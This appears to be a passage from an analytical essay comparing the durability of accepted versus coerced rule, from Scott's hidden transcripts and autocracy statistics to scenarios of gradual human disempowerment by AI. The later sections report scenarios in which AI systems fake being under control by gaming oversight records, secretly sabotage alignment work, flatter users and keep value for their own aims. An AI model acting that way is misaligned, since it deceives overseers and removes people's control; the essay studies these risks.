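Scott objected more generally to taking quiet subordination as evidence of consent. In the late 1970s he lived in a rice-growing village in Malaysia, where poor villagers were polite to their rich neighbours in public but in private called them misers and resented the combine harvesters that had taken their work. Some stole rice at night. Women who transplanted seedlings tried to avoid working for farmers who hired the machines, but gave other reasons.

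Scott developed this into a theory in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), which Dissident Voice's *In the Crevices Between Submission and Revolution* summarises. He distinguishes the public transcript, which is what subordinates and rulers say and do in front of one another, from the hidden transcript, which is what subordinates say among themselves when it is safe. Rulers control the public transcript and rarely hear the hidden one, so they may sincerely believe that their subjects love them.

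Scott compared his view with two others. According to the "thick" theory, subordinates come to believe that their rulers deserve to rule. According to the "thin" theory, they dislike their position but think it natural and inevitable. In terms of the durability thesis, the thick theory describes endorsed disempowerment and the thin theory describes resigned acceptance. Scott thought there was little evidence for the thick theory, and he doubted that either could explain how subordinates ever start a revolt. He saw subordination as a mask that people wear because they have to, and thought that wearing it was more likely to make them resent their role than believe in it.

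Scott drew partly on psychology experiments on reactance, which suggest that people value a freedom more when somebody threatens it, and that adding a threat to an argument makes the argument less persuasive. He also thought that parades and coronations did more to reassure rulers than to impress their subjects. He found a great deal of disguised resistance that fell between open revolt and real submission, such as poaching, false tax declarations, gossip and jokes with double meanings.

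He illustrated the effect of past force with the sheep he kept. After getting a shock from an electric fence, they stayed away from it, even when he forgot to switch the power back on for days. People under a ruler may avoid what is forbidden for the same reason, so their quietness can outlast the force that caused it, as it did in the Clear Fork Valley. Unlike sheep, however, people keep testing the limits.

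If Scott is right, historians have probably counted many coerced groups as accepting ones. Suppose a historian lists 20 accepted subordinations that lasted 300 years on average and 20 openly coerced ones that lasted 100, so the accepted ones appear to last 200 years longer. If people in 15 of the accepted cases were really coerced and only pretended to accept, and those cases lasted about as long as the other five, the average for coerced cases rises to 186 years and the difference shrinks to 114. Only five cases of real acceptance remain, too few to support any general conclusion.

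Scott did not claim that real consent never happens. He allowed for it under three narrow conditions:

- **A turn in power.** Many subordinates can expect to hold power themselves one day, as young people can in societies ruled by elders. They then have a reason to be patient and to imitate their superiors.
- **Isolation.** Rulers keep subordinates apart and under close watch, so that they cannot talk things over or resist even in disguise.
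- **A promise of release.** Subordinates can earn their freedom by a long record of service and obedience.

The cases in this section often meet these conditions. Leading provincials could rise to high office in the Roman empire, and a few became emperor. Roman masters often freed slaves who had served them well, whereas slaves in the American South had little hope of being freed. Mill's description of wives is close to Scott's condition of isolation. He wrote that each wife lived under the eye of her master, was closer to him than to any fellow subject, and had no means of combining against him. This may help explain why Rome's provincial elites and some women sincerely defended their position, while most American slaves probably did not.

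According to a reader's comment in *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), the political scientist Timothy Mitchell thought Scott saw too much resistance in small acts. Peasants who pilfer a little rice may do so because they believe that nothing larger will ever change, and Mitchell regarded that belief as a form of domination. Scott had already granted in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) that the idea was plausible, since most subordinate classes have lived their whole lives within the same broad social hierarchy. If Mitchell is right, an arrangement can last for centuries even though people joke and pilfer under it.

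The theory is also hard to test, because if obedience is a pretence and disobedience is resistance, it is hard to say what real acceptance would look like. Scott drew mainly on slavery, serfdom and caste, where masters demanded humiliating displays of respect. He thought his analysis less relevant to modern societies governed by technical rules and markets. In an interview for The Conversation's *When the revolution becomes the state it becomes my enemy again*, he also conceded that dividing people into dominant and dominated is too simple, because every layer of a group has things it does not say openly.

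### Complaints about abuse come first

People who accepted subordination seldom rejected it all at once. Mill observed that people under a long-established power never begin by complaining about the power itself, only about its abuse. According to Dissident Voice, the sociologist Barrington Moore described a similar sequence, in which people first criticise particular rulers for breaking the rules by which they claim to govern, then accuse the whole ruling class of breaking them, and finally reject the rules themselves.

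The women's movement followed roughly this path. Married women in Massachusetts gained control of their own property and earnings in the 1850s, decades before most of them could vote for anything. Campaigners then asked for a say in how schools were run, which seemed a natural extension of motherhood, and later for a say in how towns were run. Each demand was easier to defend because it appealed to something that had already been conceded. American slaves who treated their Sundays as a right likewise appealed to their masters' own principles.

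If complaints usually begin with abuse, a ruler who never abused his power would give people little reason to start opposing him. This is a better argument for the durability thesis than how long any of these cases lasted. Boudica's people had lived under Roman supremacy for 17 years and took up arms after Roman officials broke what her people saw as an agreement. But every promise a ruler makes gives his subjects a standard to judge him by, and rulers who win acceptance by claiming to serve people's interests make more such promises than rulers who claim nothing.

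### What the records leave out

All these arrangements combined consent with force. Rome offered baths but could also send its army, the law enforced a husband's authority, and planters who gave out garden plots could also use the whip. Historians therefore cannot tell how long benefits such as garden plots would have kept people loyal without the threat of force. At best, the cases suggest how much force was needed once people had partly accepted their position.

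Most of the surviving records also come from people with power. No Briton left an account of Roman rule in the first century. Tacitus probably invented even the most famous protest against it, a speech in which the chieftain Calgacus accuses the Romans of making a desert and calling it peace. Scott, in *Everyday forms of peasant resistance*, noted that archives are fullest when peasants threatened the state, and that at other times peasants appear mostly as anonymous contributors. Rulers also often called rebels bandits, which hides political resistance among ordinary crimes.

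Subordinated people's own testimony is not always reliable evidence that they were content, because what they say can depend on who is asking. In the 1930s a US government programme interviewed more than 2,000 former slaves. Two of its interviewers visited an elderly woman in Charleston, South Carolina, whose name appears as Susan Hamlin in one record and Susan Hamilton in the other. She told the white interviewer, whom she seems to have taken for a welfare official, that her master had been kind. The black interviewer recorded her memories of whippings and of mothers screaming when traders took their children.

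These problems mostly make acceptance look more common than it was. The choice of cases may bias the evidence the other way, by making accepted subordination look shorter than it is. People write histories of how slavery ended and how women won the vote, but no one can write such a history of an arrangement that hasn't ended. Suppose ten arrangements begin in the same year, and five last 100 years while the other five last 1,000. A historian who studies only the ones that have ended 400 years later will conclude that such arrangements last 100 years, although the true average is 550.

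The most complete cases of acceptance may be missing from the record. Mill asked whether any domination had ever seemed unnatural to those who held it, and pointed out that even Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature. If the subordinated people also find the arrangement natural, nobody is left to describe it as subordination.

The best evidence comes from moments when force weakened and people had to choose. Many American slaves left as soon as they safely could, which suggests that their loyalty had been feigned. The evidence from Roman Britain is more ambiguous. The historian Zosimus, writing around 500, reported that the Britons threw out their Roman officials in about 409. But Gildas, a sixth-century British cleric, wrote that within a few decades they were begging a Roman general to come back and save them from invaders. Even if both stories are true, we can't tell from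 them whether the Britons missed Roman rule or only the protection of Roman soldiers.

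## Whether popular regimes outlast feared ones

Stories about single places such as Roman Britain cannot show whether accepted rule usually lasts longer than feared rule, but a comparison of many governments might. A fair test would need data on how much real support each government had, how much force it used and how long it lasted. It would also have to compare governments of similar wealth and strength.

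Survival times are the easiest to measure, although many governments haven't fallen yet. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, for example, so we know only that its rule lasts at least 77 years. Researchers handle this by calculating a yearly failure rate, which doesn't require guessing when the surviving governments will fall. If ten governments ruled for a combined 200 years and four of them fell, the rate was 4 in 200, or 2% a year.

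Force is hard to measure because a government that has terrified everyone may rarely need to use violence. Support is even harder to measure. The Loop's *Why autocrats' strategies of legitimation are worth studying* points out that researchers have poor access to autocracies and that people under surveillance censor their answers. People may also desert a government because it seems about to fall, in which case low support just before a collapse is partly a result of people expecting it.

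### How long autocracies last

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine the group from which leaders come and who influences policy. A regime can therefore outlive its leader. Egypt's regime continued after extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat, because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle. In Iran in 1979, by contrast, one autocratic regime replaced another.

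The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median was only 8 years for military regimes and personalist ones, in which a single man controls policy and appointments. About 2% of monarchies ended each year, compared with about 13% of regimes in which military officers ruled together.

Tradition, which Weber counted among the sources of legitimacy, may have helped the monarchies survive. That would support the durability thesis. But several of the surviving monarchies also have oil, powerful foreign allies and royal families large enough to fill the important ministries, which could also explain their survival. Geddes and colleagues classified regimes by who held power, not by what their subjects thought of them, so their figures cannot show how much legitimacy contributed.

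Even when an autocratic regime falls, control usually does not return to the population. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes brought democracy. Regime types differ even more in their chance of becoming democracies than in how long they survive. Democracy replaced an autocratic monarchy in only one of the eight countries where such a monarchy ended. If 2% of monarchies end each year and one in eight of those becomes a democracy, the yearly chance of democracy is about 0.25%. Military regimes gave way to democracy more often than to another autocracy, so their yearly chance was above 6%. The estimate for monarchies is imprecise because it rests on only eight countries, but the gap is very wide.

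Nearly three-quarters of the regimes that lost an election or changed the rules themselves gave way to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those that fell to a coup, an uprising, rebels or an invasion. This complicates the thesis that control people accept lasts longer, because a government that wants acceptance has reason to hold elections, and people fairly reliably regain control when it loses one. However, Geddes and colleagues caution that they did not control for other differences between countries, and rulers may leave peacefully mainly where democracy already has good prospects.

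### Legitimacy, force and favours

Most autocrats rely on both popularity and fear. In *The three pillars of stability*, Gerschewski (2013) attributes the survival of autocracies to legitimation, repression and co-optation (buying off potential rivals with posts, contracts or a share of power). In *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, he argues that each addresses a different threat, with rulers seeking legitimacy among ordinary citizens, repressing the organised opposition and co-opting members of the elite.

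How much popularity helps a regime last depends on whether one support can substitute for another. Suppose popularity, the police and elite unity each fail in 10% of years, independently of one another. If any one of them is enough to keep the regime in power, the regime falls only when all three fail together, in 0.1% of years. If it needs all three, it falls in about 27% of years. A popular government with no police and a divided elite could therefore be very secure or very fragile, depending on how the supports interact.

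Gerschewski thinks autocracies combine legitimation, repression and co-optation in two main ways. Some regimes politicise everything, dividing the country into friends and enemies and harshly repressing the enemies. Others try to keep people out of politics and rely on good economic results to keep them content, much like the mild power that Tocqueville feared. Only the second kind resembles the contented society in the durability thesis, and it too keeps some repression in reserve.

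Attempts to measure the three supports have produced mixed results. Lueders and Croissant tested them on autocracies that hold competitive elections and found that they explained little about which regimes survived. Other researchers disputed how the study measured the supports, and that dispute is hard to settle without a good measure of legitimacy.

### Rulers who would rather be liked

Autocrats today rely on popularity more than their predecessors did. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that dictatorships based on mass repression have largely given way to ones that manipulate information. Older dictators killed or imprisoned thousands and publicised their brutality to deter others. Newer ones persuade people that they are competent and well-meaning, then hold elections to confirm their popularity. They still harass opponents, but they falsely accuse them of crimes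 such as fraud, encourage them to emigrate and hide their own role in any killings.

Guriev and Treisman collected new data on how autocrats keep control. They found that violence has declined, official ideologies have become rarer, and leaders talk more about their performance and less about punishing their enemies. In their later book *Spin Dictators* (2022), they reported that about 60% of the dictators who came to power in the 1970s ruled by fear, compared with fewer than 10% of those who came to power in the 2000s. The share who relied on manipulation rose from 13% to 53% between the two groups.

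People under such a ruler know who governs them and approve of him, though in Guriev and Treisman's words they believe in his merits "rationally but incorrectly". They may also fail to notice that elections no longer constrain him. Their support therefore depends partly on ignorance, and information threatens it. A small group of educated, well-connected people knows how badly the ruler governs, and he has to bribe or censor them to keep them from telling everyone else. Guriev and Treisman argue that this becomes too difficult in highly developed countries, where too many people are well informed. If so, a ruler who made his country richer and better educated would make it harder for himself to keep power this way.

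Manipulated popularity can fail quickly, as it did in Peru. Under President Alberto Fujimori, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos paid the owners of the main television channels to slant their news. He did not pay off a small cable channel, and in September 2000 it broadcast a video of him bribing an opposition congressman. Two days later Fujimori announced new elections in which he would not stand, and by the end of November he was out of office. Exposure took longer to bring down the government in Malaysia. A scandal over billions of dollars missing from a state investment fund broke in 2015, and the coalition that had governed since independence in 1957 lost power at the next election, in 2018. Its main party was back in government less than two years later.

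Rulers who lose their popularity may also fall back on fear. Hugo Chávez won repeated elections in Venezuela while oil prices were high. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, faced an economic collapse and lost the legislative election of 2015, after which he relied increasingly on arrests and violence and stayed in power for another ten years. The government had weakened the courts and the electoral authority while Venezuelans still accepted it, which made it harder for them to remove it once they no longer did.

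The spread of manipulation suggests that many rulers no longer regard terror as their best option, but it doesn't prove that manipulation keeps them in power longer than fear does. Autocrats may have adopted it because foreign governments and investors began to punish open brutality after the Cold War, or because modern economies need educated workers who are free to travel.

### Regimes born in revolution

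Some of the longest-lived modern autocracies began in civil war and mass violence. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way (2022) examined 355 autocracies since 1900 and identified twenty that came from social revolutions, in which a mass movement violently overthrows the old regime, the state collapses and the new rulers transform society by force. The Soviet Union lasted 74 years, Mexico's revolutionary regime lasted 85, and those in China, Cuba and Vietnam are still in power.

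They found that 71% of revolutionary regimes survived for at least thirty years, compared with 19% of the others. If the chance of falling were the same every year, it would be about 1.1% a year for revolutionary regimes and 5.4% for the others. Inkstick's *Revolutions and lasting change, part II* reports the average lifespans from the statistical study behind the book, which are nearly 40 years for revolutionary autocracies and 15 for the rest. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for wealth, growth, oil and type of regime. Strong ruling parties explain part of it, because the gap was smaller when revolutionary regimes were compared only with other party-based regimes. In that comparison, revolutionary regimes were a little less than half as likely to collapse in any given year.

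Levitsky and Way trace this durability to the enemies that revolutions make. New revolutionary governments seize property, attack religion or try to spread the revolution abroad, and seventeen of the twenty soon faced a civil or foreign war. War destroyed some of them, including Hungary's in 1919 and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Those that survived had a united elite, an army and police built by the revolutionaries themselves, and few independent organisations left to oppose them. After disastrous defeats in the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, Stalin withdrew to his country house. By one account, he seemed to expect the colleagues who visited him there to arrest him, but they did not, and his government survived the war.

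These regimes often survived catastrophes that would have ended any popular contentment. The Chinese Communist Party survived the famine after the Great Leap Forward, and Cuba's government survived the loss of Soviet aid. Making peace with opponents did not seem to help regimes last either. Levitsky and Way report that revolutionary governments that softened their programmes to avoid conflict, such as Bolivia's after 1952, tended to be less stable. Algeria's government is an exception, since it also took that path and has held power since 1962.

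All this suggests that feared rule can last as long as any accepted rule on record, but it doesn't quite refute the thesis that accepted rule lasts longer. Many revolutionary regimes had led mass movements, given land to peasants or driven out a colonial power, so millions of people had reasons to support them as well as fear them. Levitsky and Way sorted regimes by origin rather than popularity, so some of the most durable may have had more genuine support than the unpopular juntas in the comparison group. Twenty regimes are also too few to separate the effect of that early support from that of a loyal army.

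### Whether measured support is real

Researchers could test the thesis more directly if they knew what people under autocratic rule privately thought. A common method is the list experiment, which lets people express an opinion without stating it. Suppose a pollster divides people at random into two groups. One group reads three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy football", and each person tells her how many they agree with, but not which ones. Their answers average 1.5. The other group reads the same three statements plus "I support the president", and their answers average 2.1. The groups are otherwise alike, so the extra 0.6 should come from the added statement, which means about 60% support the president. If 85% say they support him when asked directly, about 25% may be pretending.

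Answering "two" keeps a person's view of the president hidden, but anyone in the second group who answers "zero" reveals that he does not support the president. An opponent who also dislikes everything else on the list may therefore still prefer to lie.

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used this method in two online surveys in China in 2020, each with about 2,000 people. About 94% said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, but the estimate from the lists was 65–70%. When asked directly, 85–89% agreed that China's system of government is best, compared with just over 50% using the lists. Only 8% of those who said directly that they would not protest gave fear as the reason, whereas the list results suggested that fear kept nearly 40% of all respondents from protesting. The researchers regard their estimates of support as upper limits, because some people may not have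 trusted an online survey to protect them.

Other list experiments in China have also found majority support. Hickel collects several in *Support for government in China*, with estimates including 62% for trust in national leaders and 77% for support of the central government. If these results are roughly right, most Chinese people support their government and a large minority would be afraid to protest. The government would then rest on both approval and fear, so China would fit neither side of the comparison in the durability thesis.

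Research on Russia revealed a serious weakness in the method. In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) found that list experiments in early 2015 gave Vladimir Putin about 80% support, close to the figure from direct questions. In one survey, people who saw a list of three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and people who saw the same three plus Putin supported 1.92. The difference, 0.81, implies 81% support for Putin. When the researchers repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022, the lists suggested far less support than direct questions did.

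The researchers also ran the test on people whom Russians had no reason to fear discussing, such as the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Where the table gives two estimates, each comes from a different list.

| Survey | Putin, asked directly | Putin, from lists | Castro, asked directly | Castro, from lists |
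|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 88% | 79% and 80% | 60% | 51% |
| March 2021 | 63% | 40% and 44% | 56% | 34% |
| June 2022 | 84% | 55% and 63% | 54% | 23% and 40% |

In March 2021 the lists lowered estimated support for Castro by 22 points, about as much as for Putin. Few Russians would have pretended to admire Castro out of fear, so the method probably produced much of the drop. People may undercount when a list is longer. If one person in ten forgets an item on the longer list, the estimate falls by 10 points even if everyone answers honestly.

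Frye and colleagues think Putin was most plausibly about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out that some respondents pretended to support him. The list experiments did not give a lower estimate than direct questions of support for Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the government had just jailed. Navalny may have been more popular than Russians admitted, with the experiments undercounting his support and hiding the difference, or the error may vary from one politician to another. If it varies, these experiments could not measure how popular anyone is, as Frye and colleagues (2022) noted in an earlier memo.

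The same error might account for much of the gap in China. If respondents there undercounted as much as Russians did with Castro in 2021, that would explain 22 of the nearly 30 points by which Xi's support fell. But undercounting lowers estimates, so it cannot explain why the estimate for fear rose from 8% to nearly 40%. Careless answers could have pushed both results in the observed direction. People who pick a number at random average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, and that difference of 0.5 looks like 50% agreement with the added statement, whatever it is. Carter, Carter and Schick found that leaving out inattentive respondents made little difference.

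### Eastern Europe in 1989

In May 1989 East Germany's government announced that almost 99% of voters had backed its candidates in local elections. Protests began in Leipzig that September with perhaps a thousand people, and grew to about 70,000 on 9 October and several hundred thousand by early November. The party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker, on 18 October, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. In the free election of March 1990, the communists' successor party won 16% of the vote.

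Other governments fell even faster. Czechoslovakia's party leadership resigned a week after police beat student demonstrators in Prague on 17 November. In Romania, a party congress unanimously re-elected Nicolae Ceaușescu in November, a crowd in Bucharest jeered him on 21 December, and soldiers shot him four days later. Hardly anyone had expected this. Kuran cites a survey taken in East Germany a few months after the Wall opened, in which 76% said the revolution had completely surprised them and only 5% said they had expected it.

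The speed fits Kuran's view that people had been hiding what they thought, but some of them had also changed their minds. Confidential surveys of East German apprentices found that the share who strongly identified with their country fell from about half in the mid-1980s to less than a fifth by late 1988. The parades and official election results looked the same while support declined, so anyone who judged East Germany by them would have classified it as an accepted regime a few months before it fell.

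The biggest change by 1989 was that the threat of Soviet force had gone. Soviet tanks had put down an uprising in East Germany in 1953, a revolution in Hungary in 1956 and a reforming government in Czechoslovakia in 1968, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made it clear that he would not send them again. People had wanted change for decades and acted once they could, as one would expect after coerced disempowerment if the durability thesis is right. Poland's communists, who had faced a mass opposition movement since 1980, had already negotiated a partly free election, held in June, and lost it badly.

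On 4 June, the day of that Polish election, Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese government survived. Of the 16 communist countries that existed in 1988, Geddes and colleagues count five that soon ceased to exist, one that fell to warlords, five that became democracies and five where the communists stayed in power. Levitsky and Way observe that every communist regime that lasted into the twenty-first century had come from a violent revolution, whereas the Soviet army had installed most of the governments that fell in Eastern Europe. However, the regimes of Albania, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union also had revolutionary origins, and they fell.

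Coerced rule can end within weeks, but only after it has lasted for decades, and only if the security forces hold back. East Germany's communist government had ruled for forty years when its forces held back from firing on the protests of 1989 and it fell. The Chinese Communist Party sent troops against protesters that same year and still governs China.

### Rulers, rivals and soldiers

These comparisons give the durability thesis little direct support. Nobody has trustworthy measures of private opinion under most of the 280 regimes, so it has not been possible to compare popular and feared regimes that were equally strong. The regimes that survived longest tended to have loyal security forces, a united elite and no organised rivals. Popularity may help to produce all three, but the regimes Levitsky and Way studied produced them through war.

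Regimes are also an imperfect guide to a loss of control to AI systems, because AI systems would not age as dictators do. This difference may matter less than it seems. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. Elites usually agree on a successor because they all stand to lose if they don't.

Foreign rivals have probably done more to bring regimes down than to strengthen them. East Germans could leave through Hungary once it opened its border with Austria, and West Germany was ready to take them in. But foreign enemies also helped strengthen revolutionary regimes by giving their elites a reason to stay united. If AI systems ran every major country, neither effect would work as it did in these cases, so it is hard to say whether a loss of control would last longer or end sooner.

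Every regime in these studies also needed people to work, collect taxes and carry weapons. On 9 October 1989, thousands of police and soldiers stood ready in Leipzig, and local commanders had to consider whether their men, many of them conscripts, would fire on a crowd that might include their relatives. The forces did not intervene. Commanders of the AI forces that Kulveit and colleagues describe might not have this worry, so the record of past regimes may understate how long coerced rule could last.

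## How people might come to accept or overlook control by AI

Past regimes are only a partial guide, so several writers have tried to explain why people might welcome control by AI systems or fail to notice it. They argue mainly from incentives and historical comparisons, because nobody has observed a society coming under such control. Some of their accounts explain how people could lose control but not why they would fail to take it back.

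### Success by the wrong measures

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published one of the earliest of these accounts, *What failure looks like*, in 2019. It begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but trial and error is unreliable for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Machine learning improves a system by testing huge numbers of variations against a score, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

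He thought whole institutions would drift this way. Police would reduce complaints and make people feel safer, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding their own failures. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking their money was changing the world. Legislation would seem to help voters while making it harder for them to see what was wrong.

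Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them. If the police prevent 200 burglaries, reports fall from 600 to 480. If they prevent none but make reporting so tiresome that only 40% of victims bother, reports fall to 400. Police who want fewer reports may therefore be tempted to discourage reporting instead of preventing burglaries.

There is plenty of evidence for this part of the account. In 2014, police inspectors in England and Wales estimated that forces were failing to record 19% of reported crimes. But the inspectors caught the problem, and recording improved. Christiano accepted that people would go on correcting bad measures for a while, but he feared that the system would later become too complex for human reasoning to repair. People would then hand the repairs to AI systems that also pursued something measurable. Nobody has shown that this second stage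 would happen.

If people lost control to AI systems, there might be no moment at which most of them agreed that things had gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense it, but they would also be getting richer for a time, and educated people could reasonably argue that the AI systems' aims were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano also worried that if people handled small failures well, they might never experience a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them act.

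His account is relevant to how long a loss of control would last because it describes how the measures people would use to detect the loss become unreliable. For example, a yearly record of whether parliament had rejected a bill would be useful only while nobody gained from making the record look better. If AI systems did better when they appeared to be under control, they could let parliament reject an unimportant bill each year, and the record would still suggest that parliament was in control.

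### Pressures that reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could stop a gradual loss of control by addressing one area at a time, because economic, cultural and political pressures reinforce one another. For example, people who hear the media praise automation may vote for looser rules on it. Companies could then profit more from automation and fund more of that praise.

A simple model makes the argument easier to assess. Let E be the influence people have lost over the economy and C the influence they have lost over culture. Each year people win back a share r of the first loss and a share q of the second, while a share a of each loss spreads to the other area:

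E(next year) = (1 − r)E + aC

C(next year) = (1 − q)C + aE

The table takes a to be 5%. All the figures are invented.

| Share won back each year | Total loss in the long run |
|---|---|
| 10% in both areas | Shrinks by 5% a year |
| 3% in both areas | Grows by 2% a year |
| 10% in the economy, nothing in culture | Grows by about 2% a year |

The last row supports Kulveit and colleagues. If people do nothing about culture, the total keeps growing no matter how much effort they put into the economy. Even winning back half of the economic loss every year only slows the growth to about 0.5%.

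The first row supports Tom Davidson, who wrote in a discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that he could not see why the three areas, if they start good, would not keep each other good. The links between them could spread recovery as easily as loss. Which side is right depends on whether people win back influence faster than losses spread, and neither side has measured that.

Culture then matters a great deal, because it affects how much control people want to win back. Davidson expects people to keep most of the money and so to decide, as customers, what kind of culture AI systems produce. He adds that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit replies that economists usually take people's preferences as given, whereas culture largely sets them. Anonymous social media accounts, run by people posting for small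 sums, already influence what some of the richest people in the world think.

The evidence from the Chinese textbooks suggests that Kulveit is at least partly right about preferences, although a government wrote those books to influence their readers. If culture persuaded people that they had lost nothing worth having, r and q would both fall towards zero while people still had their money and their votes. Only this part of the argument bears on whether accepted control lasts longer than imposed control. The rest explains why resistance might fail, but resistance could also fail in a population that hated what was happening.

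### A majority that would rather not know

Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger, but he set out the most convincing version of it that he could. The scenario begins with competition among about twenty leading AI companies and among several blocs of countries. Their AI systems do not seek power, but they spend some of the resources they manage on aims that are worthless to people. Anyone who uses these systems still does better than anyone who doesn't.

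1. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. If an AI wants to make paperclips, they say, who are they to judge? Some come to believe in AI rights, and others stop caring about anything more than twenty years away.
2. They choose AI systems that play down the danger. These systems are increasingly reliable wherever people can check the answers, but they go on minimising risks that lie in the future.
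3. Companies give their customers what they want. They sell AI that flatters people, do less research into what people are losing, and stop offering truthful AI on awkward topics.
4. Governments, which need AI to compete, adopt accounts of events that make their own choices look reasonable.
5. The people who object become a shrinking minority. They use AI less and start fewer companies, and those who do join in tend to change their beliefs to match. Everyone else hears their warnings as personal attacks.

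Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent systems that keep more than 99% of the value for their own purposes.

The fifth step could happen without anybody becoming poorer. If the objectors start with 30% of a country's wealth, and their wealth grows by 3% a year while everyone else's grows by 6%, their share will fall to about 9% after fifty years and about 2% after a century. But they will be more than four times as rich after the first fifty years, so they would have trouble persuading anyone, perhaps including their own children, that they had lost something.

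Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks such a large cultural change is unlikely. He argues that culture often changes radically because older people die, which he doesn't expect to happen in a world with advanced AI. A commenter replied that older people lose most of their influence long before they die, as they stop working and lose touch. Very long lives would also weaken La Boétie's argument from custom, because people who remembered being in control would still be alive to describe it.

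### Whether those in charge would let it happen

Davidson's main objection is that some people would keep their power. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If they had truthful AI, it would warn them before they lost control, and a group that small could probably agree on how to prevent it. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power, even though AI reliably does what people want, are about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

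This objection does little to weaken the claim that a loss of control lasts longer when people accept it or fail to notice it than when it is imposed by force. If a few dozen people kept control, everyone else would still have lost it, and they might be slower to reverse the loss if they liked the result.

Kulveit disputes the objection because he thinks the person at the top of an institution often serves it more than they control it, and that AI systems built to serve a state would serve the state rather than its leader. His example is Britain's tax authority, which is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs although the king has very little say in what it collects or how the money is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed.

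A co-author of the original paper replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they would be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI would be unconstrained. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same, because those who refused would fall behind.

Truthful advice might not be enough either, because leaders already choose bad advisers and ignore good ones. Davidson conceded part of this point. He thinks AI advisers would be more likely to warn people adequately about everyone's death than about a future that is merely much worse than it could have been. A loss of control that leaves people content would be a danger of the second kind.

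Davidson argues that people could respond to gradual problems as they emerged, and one version of this argument addresses how long a gradual loss of control could last. The scenario requires AI systems to stay slightly misaligned for decades. But people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human. Either the systems would make progress, with each improvement helping with the next, or they would secretly sabotage the work, which would mean they were seeking power after all. In either case, they might not stay slightly misaligned for long.

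Davidson suggests two answers. Alignment might become harder as AI systems become more capable, so that even enormous effort is never enough. And a society that no longer sees a problem will devote less and less effort to solving it. The second answer depends on people no longer seeing the problem, which the scenario assumes.

### Beliefs that welcome replacement

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit tries to explain how the beliefs in Davidson's first step could spread. Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be good, heroic or inevitable. In his account, ideas spread when they suit the minds they reach, whether or not they are true, and he thinks relieving an uncomfortable tension can help an idea spread.

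AI creates several such tensions. The people who build it usually know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they want to think of themselves as good. Others feel sad that machines may make their skills pointless, or have always believed that technical progress improves life. Successionism relieves all these tensions by presenting the builders as heroes and what people lose as progress. It can also draw on existing beliefs, such as that humans are cruel, that excluding digital minds from moral concern is a form of prejudice, or that AI systems are humanity's children.

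Kulveit shows that these beliefs exist by quoting well-known technologists who express them, but he does not show how many people hold them or that tension causes them to spread. Researchers could test his prediction that the tension is strongest among people closest to AI development.

Richard Ngo, who also writes about AI safety, objected that one could tell much the same story about people who fear AI. Another commenter worried that explaining beliefs by the comfort they bring could discredit almost any belief. Kulveit agreed that fears about AI were also a strange case. But he said that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had described, so he doubted that these views had spread because of good arguments. Even if he is right, the origin of a belief does not show that it is false, so Barnett's case for accepting human decline still needs an answer on its merits.

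Another commenter compared the prospect of an AI takeover with that of death. Some people accept death as inevitable, some avoid thinking about it, and some persuade themselves that it gives life meaning. He thought acceptance was the most likely response to AI as well. If so, a population that appeared to welcome AI control would mostly be resigned to it, and might act once people saw that change was possible.

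A belief that people adopt to relieve distress, like the fox's belief that the grapes he can't reach are sour, may help them hand over control but may not last, because they would no longer need it if the alternative became available. Successionism could therefore keep a loss of control in place only if something else sustained the belief.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit's candidate is AI itself. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* describes how Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, prophesied in 1856 that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. According to the historian Jeff Peires, many believers first blamed the failure on the minority who had kept their cattle. The belief later died out.

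Kulveit infers that there has always been a limit to how much a belief can harm the people who hold it. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly spreads badly, but that limit disappears if the virus lives mainly in another species. Ideas that spread mainly among AI systems could likewise spread without keeping people alive or in charge. He gives a harmless example from 2024, when Google's AI suggested putting glue in pizza sauce because of an old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing her article as a source for the recipe.

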